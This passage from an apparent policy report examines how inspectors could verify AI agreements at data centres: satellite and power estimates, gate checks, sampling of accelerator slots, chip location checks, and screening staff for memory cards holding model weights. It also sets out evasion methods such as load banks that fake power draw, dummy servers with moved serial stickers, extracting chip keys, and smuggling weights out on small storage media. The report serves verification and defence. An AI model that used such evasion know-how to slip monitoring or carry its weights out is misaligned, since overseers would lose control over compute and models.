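The evidence better supported TWZ's view that Iran had sealed the entrances. Most of the vehicles looked like dump trucks, which are well suited to carrying dirt but a strange choice for moving centrifuges. The bulldozers also fit this explanation, and images taken after the strikes showed entrances packed with earth. The nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis also thought that Iran had sealed them.

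But sealing the tunnels doesn't rule out that uranium was removed earlier. Lewis pointed out that if Iran could drive trucks up to Fordow in broad daylight, it could have moved uranium too. WBHM's *Satellites show damage to Iran's nuclear program* reported that experts believed Iran could have removed its enriched uranium before the attack. One image a day would have had a one in twelve chance of capturing a two-hour loading, though intelligence agencies presumably had many more images than the public did.

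Analysts settled part of the question because the dirt remained after the trucks left. Satellite images can also show where earth has been removed. Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (June 2026) cites a CNN report, based on satellite images, that Iran later dug out 50 of the 69 bombed tunnel entrances at its underground missile sites. Earthworks last for weeks, so occasional images are enough to count them. A truck that collects drums from a paved yard may leave nothing for a later image to show.

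Even a clear image of cargo may not establish what it is. On 9 June 2025, an Airbus satellite photographed a flatbed truck carrying 18 blue containers in plain sight at a tunnel in the nuclear complex near Isfahan. *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025* (Balluffier, 2026) cites experts who considered the arrangement consistent with hazardous or sensitive material, perhaps highly enriched uranium, and others who thought Iran might have wanted the satellite to see the containers.

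The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, believes that most of Iran's highly enriched uranium is still at Isfahan, though he called this "our best estimate" in AP's *Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is Still at the Isfahan Site* (2026). His inspectors have not been back to check the material or their seals since the June 2025 war. Inspectors can use satellite imagery to decide which tunnel to open first, but they still have to open it to verify what is inside.

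### Estimating a data centre's power from above

A data centre is in one respect easier to assess from the air than a chemical plant, because nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat, which the site must remove, usually with large outdoor equipment. Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, estimates a site's computing capacity from this equipment.

Epoch AI first finds sites through news reports and satellite images, according to its *Methodology*. It then studies commercial images alongside any building permits and company statements, and uses models to estimate the power available to the computers. Chillers and cooling towers are especially helpful because their number and size indicate how much heat they can remove. A substation's transformers give a second estimate, since they limit how much electricity the site can draw from the grid.

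Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* claims that the method estimates capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". But even an accurate estimate of a site's total power leaves some uncertainty about its computers, because cooling and other equipment add 20–50% to the power the computers use, according to Epoch AI. If a site draws 200 megawatts in total, its computers could be using anywhere from 133 to 167 megawatts. At 120 kilowatts per rack, the difference is about 280 racks, or 20,000 accelerators.

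Converting power into computing capacity requires another step. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site's computers at 237 megawatts and the equivalent of 199,000 H100 accelerators. The second figure depends on which of Google's own chips are inside, which a satellite can't see. If the operator replaced old chips with more efficient ones, the cooling equipment might look exactly the same.

The method can expose an exaggerated claim. When Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, a satellite image published by Epoch AI suggested that it had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site has since grown, and by September 2026 Epoch AI put it at about 946 megawatts. Cooling capacity is not a strict limit on a site's power, however, because the same chillers can remove more heat in cold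 weather.

Most of these estimates also draw on public records. Epoch AI put Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at about 691 megawatts using land-use maps and gas turbine permits as well as images of cooling equipment, according to TechSpot. A state hiding an undeclared site would not publish permits for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that at open sites, images in turn provide an independent check on permits and company statements.

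A state could also disguise the site itself. Wasil and colleagues mention building the data centre underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment looks normal. They still consider infrared images promising for finding hidden sites, because so much heat is hard to conceal.

### Whether missing racks would show

The cooling equipment indicates how much hardware a site could run, but not how much is inside on a given day. If the operator removes some of the racks, the rooftop chillers and the substation remain, so an optical image looks the same.

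The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 gigawatts of computer power between them, an average of about 160 megawatts each. A site of that size filled with GB200 racks would hold roughly 1,300 of them. If the operator removed a tenth, it would have to move 130 racks containing about 9,400 accelerators. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives each rack a height of a little over 2 metres and a footprint of around half a square metre. At 1.4 tonnes each, the 130 racks would weigh about 180 tonnes and fit on eight large lorries.

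Satellites might well photograph some of those lorries, especially if the crew used a single dock for 16 hours. But from above, lorries carrying racks away look the same as ones that have just delivered them. Many AI sites are still growing, with builders and suppliers coming and going every day. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 395 megawatts in 2028, so eight extra lorries there would hardly stand out.

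With the racks gone, the site would also give off about 16 megawatts less heat. A Landsat satellite might pass over only once during a challenge inspection, and a single reading can't show a change. Even with an earlier image for comparison, an analyst would have to separate a 10% drop in heat from the effects of wind, sunshine and an ordinary fall in demand. Removing half the hardware would be easier to notice, unless the operator replaced the missing heat.

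### Power and heat readings from the perimeter band

Inspectors in the perimeter band could take continuous readings from much closer, if an AI agreement allowed it. They would most likely measure the electricity entering the site and the heat leaving it.

Electricity is the better choice. An overhead line that crosses the band produces a magnetic field that rises and falls with the current. A site that draws 200 megawatts through one 138-kilovolt line needs about 840 amperes in each of the line's three wires. If the operator shut down a tenth of the racks and their share of the cooling, the current would drop by about 84 amperes. A magnetic sensor on the ground could detect that change without touching the line. It would miss electricity from gas turbines inside the site, and buried cables would be harder to measure.

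Heat is more difficult to measure accurately. For a site that cools its equipment with outside air, the heat that leaves is

*Q* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T*,

where *m* is the mass of air per second, *c* is the heat capacity of air (about 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree) and Δ*T* is how much the air warms up. Removing 1 megawatt with air that warms by 10°C takes 100 kilograms of air a second. If the inspectors misjudge the temperature rise by one degree, their estimate of the heat is wrong by 10%, as much as removing a tenth of the racks would change it. Cooling towers that evaporate water make matters worse, because much of the heat leaves as water vapour without warming the air much, and a thermal camera mostly misses it.

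Both measurements need a baseline. If the operator removed the racks before the inspectors arrived, the sensor would show only a steady current at the lower level. The electricity company's meter records could reveal the earlier drop, but they may be in an office far from the site, where a challenge inspection team has no right to go. An AI agreement would therefore have to require operators to file such records regularly.

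*Verifying International Agreements on AI* goes further and proposes power meters inside data centres. Both sides would vet the meters in advance, and the readings would help inspectors check whether the computing an operator declares adds up to the total its chips performed. The report warns that technical problems remain unsolved, including how to predict how much power a given AI workload should use.

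A determined operator could also keep the readings steady by replacing the 130 missing racks with load banks, which are large heaters that electricians use to test new data centres. The heaters and their cooling would draw about 20 megawatts. At $60 per megawatt-hour, running them for eight days would cost around $230,000, which is trivial for the owner of such a site. Alternatively, if the remaining accelerators had been running below full power, the operator could give them meaningless calculations. Some operators already do this for a legitimate reason, because thousands of chips pausing at once can disturb the electricity grid.

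Inspectors might catch an operator that carelessly replaced accelerators with heaters. A heater draws constant power, whereas a training run's demand often jumps and dips within seconds, so a fast sensor could detect an unusually smooth pattern. But the operator could switch the heaters on and off to imitate a training run, or attribute the smooth pattern to batteries. A sudden drop in power just after notification would be good evidence that something had changed, but the absence of a drop wouldn't show that the accelerators were still there.

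## Detecting the removal of accelerators and servers

Heaters can draw as much power as missing accelerators, so inspectors have to count the accelerators and check what leaves the site. If 100 accelerators are missing from a hall with slots for 10,000, checking about 300 randomly chosen slots gives a 95% chance of finding a gap. Inspectors also need a trustworthy list to compare the count with, and a way to confirm that the hardware in the slots is real. US prosecutors allege that smugglers have staged thousands of dummy servers for audits. The gate checks below are proposals or reasoning by analogy. The nearest binding rules are US export controls, which give no powers to international inspectors.

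### A gate check for hardware

Suppose that an AI agreement lets inspectors check all freight leaving a data centre. A lorry arrives at the gate with ten crates, and the driver explains that they hold broken servers on their way to the manufacturer for repair. A thorough check could go like this:

1. **Log the vehicle.** The inspectors record the time, registration, haulage company and destination, and photograph the load.
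2. **Weigh it.** They weigh the lorry when it enters and again when it leaves. Ten servers at 150 kilograms each, with their crates, should add 1,500 kilograms. A weighbridge that reads to the nearest 20 kilograms would reveal an eleventh server, but not a few loose accelerator cards.
3. **X-ray or open the crates.** An X-ray can show that a crate labelled "pumps" contains circuit boards and heat sinks. It can't distinguish a working accelerator from a dead one.
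4. **Read the serial numbers.** The inspectors need the number of each server and of the eight accelerators inside. Heat sinks may hide the accelerators' labels, so the quickest method is often to plug the server in and have it list its own parts.
5. **Compare the papers.** The serial numbers should match the waybill, the repair order and the site's inventory.
6. **Seal the crates.** The inspectors fit numbered seals, and someone at the repair centre confirms that they arrived intact. Without that person, the lorry could stop at another data centre on the way.

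Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors could log and search the lorry, but they would probably need the inspected state's agreement to weigh or X-ray it.

If each crate takes 15 minutes, this lorry would wait two and a half hours. That is tolerable for a planned repair shipment, but inspectors could save most of that time by watching staff pack the crates. They should also check rubbish skips and returned packaging, because a technician can put a server in a skip as easily as in a crate, and skips aren't expected to have waybills.

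### Broken parts, upgrades and leases

Hardware regularly leaves data centres for legitimate reasons. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days. If Meta had replaced a GPU after each of these faults, it would have been replacing them at a rate of about 6% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 accelerators would send back about 12 a week.

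An operator could hide removals among these returns. If it doubled its reported failures, it could remove 100 working accelerators in about two months. It could remove only about 14 this way in the eight days that a challenge inspection can last, so the method is more useful to an operator removing accelerators gradually than to one surprised by an inspection.

Inspectors can ask for different evidence depending on the reason the operator gives:

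| Reason for the departure | Supporting evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Error logs from before the inspection, and a receipt from the repair centre | The part works normally on a test bench |
| Upgrade | Orders and building plans made months earlier, and new hardware arriving | The "upgrade" begins the day after notification |
| End of a lease | A contract with a return date, and confirmation from the owner | The owner can't say where the hardware is going |

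Passing a bench test does not prove that a single accelerator works, because some fail only after hours of heavy use. But if an operator declares 12 accelerators broken and all 12 pass, the operator would need a convincing explanation.

The simplest way to handle failed accelerator cards is to keep them on site. Two weeks of broken cards would fit in a locked cupboard, which inspectors could seal until they leave. Hardware removed for upgrades or lease returns is too bulky to store this way, but operators plan these removals well in advance. An agreement could require notice of any large shipment and postpone unannounced ones until the inspection ends, which would be a small burden for an honest operator.

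### Why the gate needs a baseline

A gate log records only the hardware that enters and leaves a site, so inspectors also need a starting count to tell whether any is missing. If a site starts with 10,000 accelerators, receives 200 and ships out 150, inspectors should find 10,050. If they find 9,950, then 100 have gone missing.

The baseline inventory should list each accelerator's serial number, server and slot, because a bare total would not reveal a swap for obsolete hardware.

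*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that governments declare their AI data centres, count and identify the chips in them, and keep a registry of owners and locations. An owner who sold a chip would have to report the buyer and the new location. Inspectors would visit and check that a random sample of the expected chips was present. According to the paper, starting such a registry would be hard because millions of AI chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips would be easier to register, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

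For existing chips, the notes to the draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It suggest that governments require owners to report every cluster above the 16-H100 limit. Officials could check the reports against distributors' sales and financial records, and interview technicians who build data centres.

The inspected state can leave accelerators out of its declarations, just as it can leave vehicles out of a gate log it keeps. If a baseline relies only on those declarations, inspectors can't use it to detect the removal of undeclared accelerators. The manufacturer's delivery records are a better starting point because the site's operator doesn't control them, although a buyer can deceive the manufacturer too.

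### Working without a baseline

At an undeclared site, inspectors would have to reconstruct the original inventory from what remains. Suppose they find a hall with 1,150 servers, each holding eight accelerators, and suspect that more were there a week ago. They could compare four kinds of evidence:

- **Empty slots.** The racks have 100 gaps with mounting rails already fitted. This suggests room for 1,250 servers, but many operators leave gaps because a full rack would need more power or cooling than the hall can supply.
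- **Cabling.** Loose network and power cables hang in 90 of the gaps. Nobody cables a slot that is meant to stay empty. If the network switches recorded that all 90 connections failed on the same night, the inspectors also know when the servers went.
- **Purchase records.** The manufacturer's invoices show 1,260 servers delivered to this address. A few could be spares or have moved to another site.
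- **Power history.** The electricity company's records from last month fit about 1,200 to 1,300 servers, which is too rough to settle the number but rules out a hall that was never fuller than it is now.

Each item has an innocent explanation, but together they point to roughly 90 to 110 missing servers. The invoices and power records are the most valuable because copies exist outside the site. The operator can pull out loose cables, remove rails and wipe the switches' logs, but a crew that has just removed 100 servers in a hurry may not have time to do this.

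These methods can't identify the missing servers unless the invoices include serial numbers. They also work poorly in a new hall, because half-empty racks and dangling cables are normal in a data centre under construction.

### How many slots to check

Inspectors with a baseline don't have to check every slot. If *m* of *N* accelerators are missing, a randomly chosen slot has a probability of 1 − *m*/*N* of being full. The probability that *n* random slots are all full is (1 − *m*/*N*)ⁿ. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one gap, inspectors need that figure to be no more than 1 − *p*, which gives

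*n* ≈ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *m*/*N*).

The formula assumes that inspectors might pick the same slot twice. If they never do, they need slightly fewer checks, or far fewer when very few accelerators are missing. The table gives both results for a 95% chance of detection at a site with 10,000 slots, assuming each check takes one inspector five minutes.

| Missing accelerators | Checks by the formula | Checks with no repeats | Inspector-hours with no repeats |
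|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 29 | 2 |
| 100 | 299 | 294 | 25 |
| 10 | 2,995 | 2,588 | 216 |
| 1 | 29,956 | 9,500 | 792 |

A loss of 1% is easy to find, but finding a loss of ten accelerators, though possible, would take almost two-thirds of the active inspection time that the team in the workshop's fictional chemical case had left after staffing the gates.

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of accelerators missing, not on the size of the site, so the removal of a given number is harder to detect at a larger site. If 100 accelerators disappear from a site with 100,000, inspectors need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of noticing. Yet 100 accelerators is six times the largest cluster that the draft treaty would allow to go unmonitored.

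The number of servers inspectors need to check also depends on how the operator removes the accelerators. Suppose 10,000 accelerators sit in 1,250 servers, and inspectors open servers at random and look for all eight accelerators in each. If the operator took one accelerator from each of 100 servers, inspectors need to open only about 36. If it took 13 whole servers, they need to check nearly 290. Missing servers leave holes that inspectors can see by walking along the racks, so a sensible operator would fill them.

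The calculation can be wrong if the operator knows in advance which slots the inspectors will choose, so the inspectors should draw them at random, on the spot, from the complete list. It can also be wrong if hardware moves during the count. If inspectors check one hall on Monday and another on Tuesday, staff could move the same servers to the second hall overnight unless the doors have seals or cameras.

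Repairs also leave slots empty. If a failed accelerator takes two weeks to replace, an honest site with 10,000 slots has about 23 gaps at any time, and a sample of 300 would hit at least one about half the time. A gap alone is weak evidence of removal, so inspectors have to ask for the repair record. A gap with no record dated before the notification deserves much more attention.

### Dummy servers and moved labels

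The formula also assumes that inspectors can tell a full slot from an empty one. A criminal case in New York suggests how someone might exploit that assumption. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* reports that in March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers with advanced GPUs to China. One of the men was a co-founder and senior executive of the American company that made the servers.

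According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed, with the support of false documents, to be their end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. That sum would have bought about 16,000 H100s at the mid-2025 price given in *If Anyone Builds It*, which is around $500,000 for 16.

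When the manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the originals were supposed to be, including at a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025. Some of the same replicas were later prepared for a US Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December. One defendant and a broker allegedly loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the replicas and their boxes.

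These are allegations, and the law presumes the defendants innocent. Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the Commerce Department's inspection, so it is unclear whether it fooled anyone. If the allegations are true, a team that counted boxes and read stickers would have found nothing wrong, even if it had compared the stickers with the shipping papers. Surveillance cameras caught the two men at work, which is a good argument for continuous footage over occasional visits.

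Other cases provide less detail about methods. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges in Florida in 2025 against four people accused of conspiring to export Nvidia GPUs illegally to China. In March 2026, the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* described an alleged plan to buy millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that the would-be smugglers failed its checks and received no GPUs from it. Nvidia has an interest in that account, but paperwork is plausibly easier to check before a sale, when the seller can refuse, than when a lorry is waiting at the gate.

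Prosecutions are a biased sample because they leave out successful smugglers. They show which tricks people are accused of trying, but not how often those tricks work.

If a check recognises a dummy only with probability *d*, inspectors have to replace *m* with *d* × *m* in the sampling formula. Suppose an operator has replaced 100 of 10,000 accelerators with dummies, and reading the label exposes one dummy in ten. The inspectors then need about 3,000 checks instead of 300, so a better test would save them far more work than a bigger team would.

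### Testing whether the hardware is real

Inspectors could check that an accelerator is genuine by giving it a random number, having it multiply large matrices generated from that number, and timing the answer. A dummy would give no answer, and an older chip would be too slow. Using a hair dryer to move a sticker onto the case wouldn't help either one pass, because the test doesn't depend on what is written there.

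Some accelerators, including the H100, also hold a private key, a secret number that the chip can use to sign a message. The inspectors can check the signature against the manufacturer's records to identify the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it is unclear how well these keys would withstand a state's attempts to extract them.

Another way to cheat is to put a small computer in the dummy that forwards the inspectors' questions to the real accelerator in another city. The inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the rack from the network for the few minutes the test takes. That would interrupt customers' work on the rack, so a sample of 300 is much easier to justify than a test of the whole hall.

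Boxed servers in a warehouse have no power or cooling, but inspectors could pick a few at random, unpack them and start them on a bench. If the auditors in the New York case had tried this with even one of the alleged dummies, it would not have started.

The same paper estimates when several methods of tracking chips could be ready:

| Method | Time until ready | Main weakness in detecting a removal |
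|---|---|---|
| Registry of owners and locations | Under a year | A dishonest owner can leave chips out |
| Physical count with identity checks | Under a year | It covers only the day of the visit |
| Cameras inside the halls | Under a year | Blind spots, and somebody has to review the footage |
| Tamper-evident seals or packaging on chips | One to five years | They reveal tampering but don't prevent it |
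| Location reporting by chips | Two to four years | Someone may extract the private key |

The estimates date from November 2024. The paper's preferred option is cameras that inspectors install themselves and point at the chips, which would record anyone removing, adding or altering one. Cameras complement random checks well because a count confirms that the accelerators are there, and the footage covers the time until the next count.

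A chip that is still in its slot may no longer be trustworthy if someone has opened it to copy its key or disable its monitoring. Inspectors therefore have to check the seals on some of the remaining chips for tampering, as well as investigate any missing chips.

### Chips that report their location

If accelerators could reliably report where they were, inspectors might not need to visit so often. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) divides methods of locating them into three groups. In asset-reported methods, the device reports its own position. Topology-based methods infer the position from the surrounding network, and delay-based methods measure how long messages take to arrive.

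Delay is the hardest to fake, because a chip can't reply faster than the signal travels, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a trusted server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip can be no more than 200 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. By waiting before it replies, a chip can only make itself appear further away than it is.

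Timing an accelerator's replies over a network is accurate enough to show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Shenzhen, but it is of little use for detecting removal from a site. Moving an accelerator to a warehouse 5 kilometres away adds 0.05 milliseconds to the reply time, which is too small to distinguish from the normal variation of network traffic. The accelerator also has to be switched on and connected. If it stops replying, it may have been removed, but at a site with 12 failures a week it may also be broken.

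The private key is the main vulnerability. Someone who extracted it could leave a cheap device with a copy of the key at the old site and use the accelerator elsewhere. The device's replies would still come from the right place with a valid signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests a tamper-proof enclosure containing the accelerator and a second, secure processor. If anyone broke into the enclosure, the accelerator could destroy itself. The paper's estimate is one to two years for development and another year for production and retrofitting.

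Experts and lobbyists disagree about how ready chip-tracking technology is. Dorsey's Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), points to demonstrations of delay-based verification on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the requirements, recalls Nvidia's representatives privately telling him "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

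The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks are unreliable at scale and could weaken the chips' security. It compares the checks to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a government backdoor. A researcher found a major flaw in that chip in 1994. This objection is stronger against a hidden access channel than against a chip that only signs a reply, though any added software can contain mistakes.

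The disagreement is partly about who is trying to cheat. Timing replies is technically simple, and it would make smuggling harder for a group with only basic equipment. An AI agreement would have to withstand a government that can take chips apart in a laboratory, and the demonstrations on H100s don't establish whether timing replies would work against one.

### What American law would require

In December 2026, a mandatory tracking scheme was close to becoming law in the United States. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

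Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a version of the act in June. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could take several forms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic statements from a reliable company that every chip is accounted for, provided it controls their operation, repair and disposal
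- location checks that time replies to a trusted server
- another method that gives the department significant confidence.

The condition on repair and disposal is sensible because a removal is easiest to disguise as repair or disposal. The amendment would also let the department record each chip's location and user, which is close to a baseline inventory. But it does not direct the department to require location mechanisms that involve physical changes to the hardware, so exporters might never have to fit the tamper-proof enclosures that would best protect a chip's key.

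Rehman, who has no legal background, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the act's "periodic" audits need not be random or short-notice, so a company could prepare for them. The New York allegations support that concern, since the men with the hair dryer were supposedly preparing for an inspection they knew about. The act also does not seem designed to create a large inspectorate. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version approved in committee would add work for ten full-time employees, mostly on regulations, licences and reports.

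Nvidia is imposing monitoring on some customers before the law requires it. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out accelerators would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. The largest single data centres hold more GPUs than that. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing to use the software.

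Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it works on three generations of chips, but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the two newest. The H100 belongs to the oldest. Nvidia has not explained how it will establish a chip's location during government audits.

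None of this could be copied unchanged into an international agreement. The June text exempts chips inside the United States, where many of the largest AI sites are, and Nvidia's tool reports to an American company. China would be very unlikely to accept a count of its own accelerators on those terms, or an assurance that the American ones were all still in their racks.

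## Small storage media and the screening of people

A model's weights fit on a memory card, so someone can carry a model out of a data centre without removing any accelerators. The chemical treaty's exemption for departing people and their private cars therefore matters more at a data centre than at a chemical plant, where moving a stockpile still takes trucks. Even if an AI agreement dropped the exemption, as the draft treaty on superintelligence would, searches would probably find drives much more often than memory cards.

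### How small a model is

A model with one trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per weight and 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Compressing the weights to half a byte each reduces quality somewhat but cuts the model to 500 gigabytes.

The table compares that with current storage media. All figures are approximate, and the times are for a computer that can supply data as fast as the medium can record it.

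| Medium | Capacity of the largest models | Weight | Time to write 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSD memory card | 2 TB | Under 1 g | 3 to 9 hours |
| Stick-shaped (M.2) solid-state drive | 8 TB | 10 g | 17 minutes |
| 3.5-inch hard disk | More than 30 TB | 700 g | 1 hour |
| Data-centre solid-state drive | More than 100 TB | Under 200 g | 6 minutes |

A courier who wants only one model gains nothing from the larger media, so the card is the obvious choice. But the card is slow and has to stay plugged into a machine for hours, during which cameras and system logs could record it. Filling four cards at once would take a quarter of the time.

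Extending the search to private cars would help less at an AI facility than at a chemical plant. Inspectors can see at a glance whether a car contains a drum, but they might have to take off the door panels to find a memory card. Searching people at the door of the data hall, before they reach the car park, would work better.

### How well screening works

A walk-through metal detector creates a changing magnetic field, which makes small currents flow in any metal that passes through it. A drive in an aluminium case should set off the detector easily. The only metal in a memory card is its thin copper tracks and gold contacts, so a detector sensitive enough to detect one would probably react to zips and belt buckles too.

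Airport body scanners mostly use millimetre waves, which pass through clothing and bounce off skin and solid objects. The waves are about a centimetre long, so a card measuring 15 by 11 millimetres is close to the smallest object the scanners could detect. The waves don't penetrate the body, so a scanner would miss a card in someone's mouth.

Governments publish few detection rates. The US classifies its standards for how often each machine must detect a prohibited item, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2023). In leaked results from 2015, undercover testers reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, and most of those items would have been much larger than a memory card.

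More is known about false alarms. In 2011, ProPublica's *Sweating Bullets* collected rates from several trials of body scanners. The last column applies these rates to a shift of 500 people.

| Trial | False-alarm rate | Needless second searches among 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, millimetre waves | 54% | 270 |
| Seattle-Tacoma, millimetre waves, 1996 | 31% | 155 |
| Rome and Milan, millimetre waves | 23% | 115 |
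| Manchester, X-rays | Under 5% | Under 25 |

In the Hamburg trial of 809,000 passengers, most false alarms came from sweat, buttons and folds in clothing. The manufacturer blamed poor preparation of passengers, but the German interior ministry denied this. Defense Daily's *ATR Capability for Body Imagers Still High on False Alarms* reports an even higher false alarm rate of 70–80% at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, but that figure includes "nuisance" alarms.

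These machines are old, and newer software produces fewer false alarms. Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective* quotes an official of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport screening, who said a new algorithm had halved the false-alarm rate. At half of Hamburg's rate, 135 people out of 500 would still need a second search. Manchester's low rate came from X-ray scanners, which the European Union banned from airports in 2011. Data-centre staff would have even more reason than passengers to object to X-rays, because they would be scanned after every shift.

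### When 500 people go home

Suppose 500 people leave a campus at the end of a shift and the scanner has a 5% false-alarm rate. It would send 25 innocent people to a second search. If each search takes three minutes, three searchers would need 25 minutes to clear them, which is tolerable. At Hamburg's false-alarm rate, the searchers would need four and a half hours.

Suppose that one of the 500 is carrying a memory card, that the scanner detects it 60% of the time, and that a hand search then finds it half the time. These rates are invented, but they are generous for something so small. The courier would have a 70% chance of getting through. An alarm would also be weak evidence, because only about one in 43 would come from the courier. After two dozen false alarms caused by sweaty shirts, a searcher may check the next person less carefully.

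Screening bags involves a similar trade-off. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested professional screeners and told them in some trials to be quicker to call a bag suspicious. The screeners then found more prohibited items but also stopped more harmless bags. The results fit the formula

*z*(hit rate) = *a* + 0.6 × *z*(false-alarm rate),

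where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve and *a* reflects how good the screener is. If a screener finds 70% of hidden drives with a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives these alternatives for 500 bags that contain no drive:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless bags opened | Hidden drives found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 55% |
| 5% | 25 | 70% |
| 20% | 100 | 84% |

Screeners also get worse when there is almost never anything to find. Airports counter this by projecting pictures of weapons onto the X-ray images of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes. Inspectors could do the same with pictures of drives and send a colleague through the body scanner with a hidden memory card.

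A ban on personal devices is probably the most useful measure. If 500 people carry phones, each phone could hold some or all of a model, and inspectors can't read an encrypted phone. If nobody may bring a device in, anyone leaving with one has to explain it. A ban is also easier to enforce in the data hall than across a whole campus. If only 40 of the 500 people work there, a 5% false-alarm rate means two needless searches per shift.

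That works only if the other 460 people can't reach the weights from their desks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep model weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. Without such security, an engineer could download the weights to an office laptop and avoid the metal detector.

### What data centres already do

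Large operators already screen their own staff. According to Microsoft's *Datacenter physical access security*, everyone goes through full-body metal detection when entering and leaving the data-centre floor, and may take in only approved devices. Cameras monitor the front and back of every rack. An older Microsoft blog post, *Physical Data Center Security*, also recommends searching people and their bags on entry and exit. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had metal detectors in its data halls by 2015, when an AWS speaker claimed that nothing could go in or out without setting off an alarm (Fortune, 2015).

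Operators also track their storage media. Google scans the barcode of every hard drive from acquisition to destruction, according to *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020). Staff wipe retired drives and shred any they can't wipe, according to the *Google Security Overview* (Google, 2024). AWS promises in *Data Layer* that media that held customer data stay under its control until it has securely decommissioned them.

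Microsoft keeps its surveillance recordings for at least 90 days unless local law requires otherwise, so inspectors could use them to review the hours after notification when nobody has to record what leaves the site. They could also use the drive records as a baseline inventory of storage, as long as they count the drives waiting in the crusher room too.

However, operators designed these controls to stop employees from stealing customers' data. An inspection has to allow for the operator itself being dishonest and telling its guards to let a courier through. The crusher room would also give a guilty developer a routine way to destroy evidence. An AI agreement would need to ban the shredding of drives during an inspection, or at least have inspectors record each drive's serial number and keep the drive under seal until the inspection ends.

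### Exit searches at nuclear sites

Nuclear plants are the obvious precedent for searching people as they leave. Sites that handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium commonly send departing workers through detectors that pick up the gamma rays and neutrons these materials emit. Workers don't have to undress or empty their pockets, and the detectors don't reveal private belongings such as letters or medicines.

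A thief could wrap highly enriched uranium in lead, since a few millimetres block most of its gamma rays. Sites therefore often pair the radiation detector with a metal detector, which can detect the lead.

Storage media emit no radiation and need no shielding, but they do have a smell. *The Role of Olfaction in Dogs*, a review from January 2026, lists electronic devices among the things detection dogs can find. A dog could be useful in a car park or a locker room. It would probably be less useful inside a data hall, where it would be surrounded by electronics and the staff's clothes might smell of them too.

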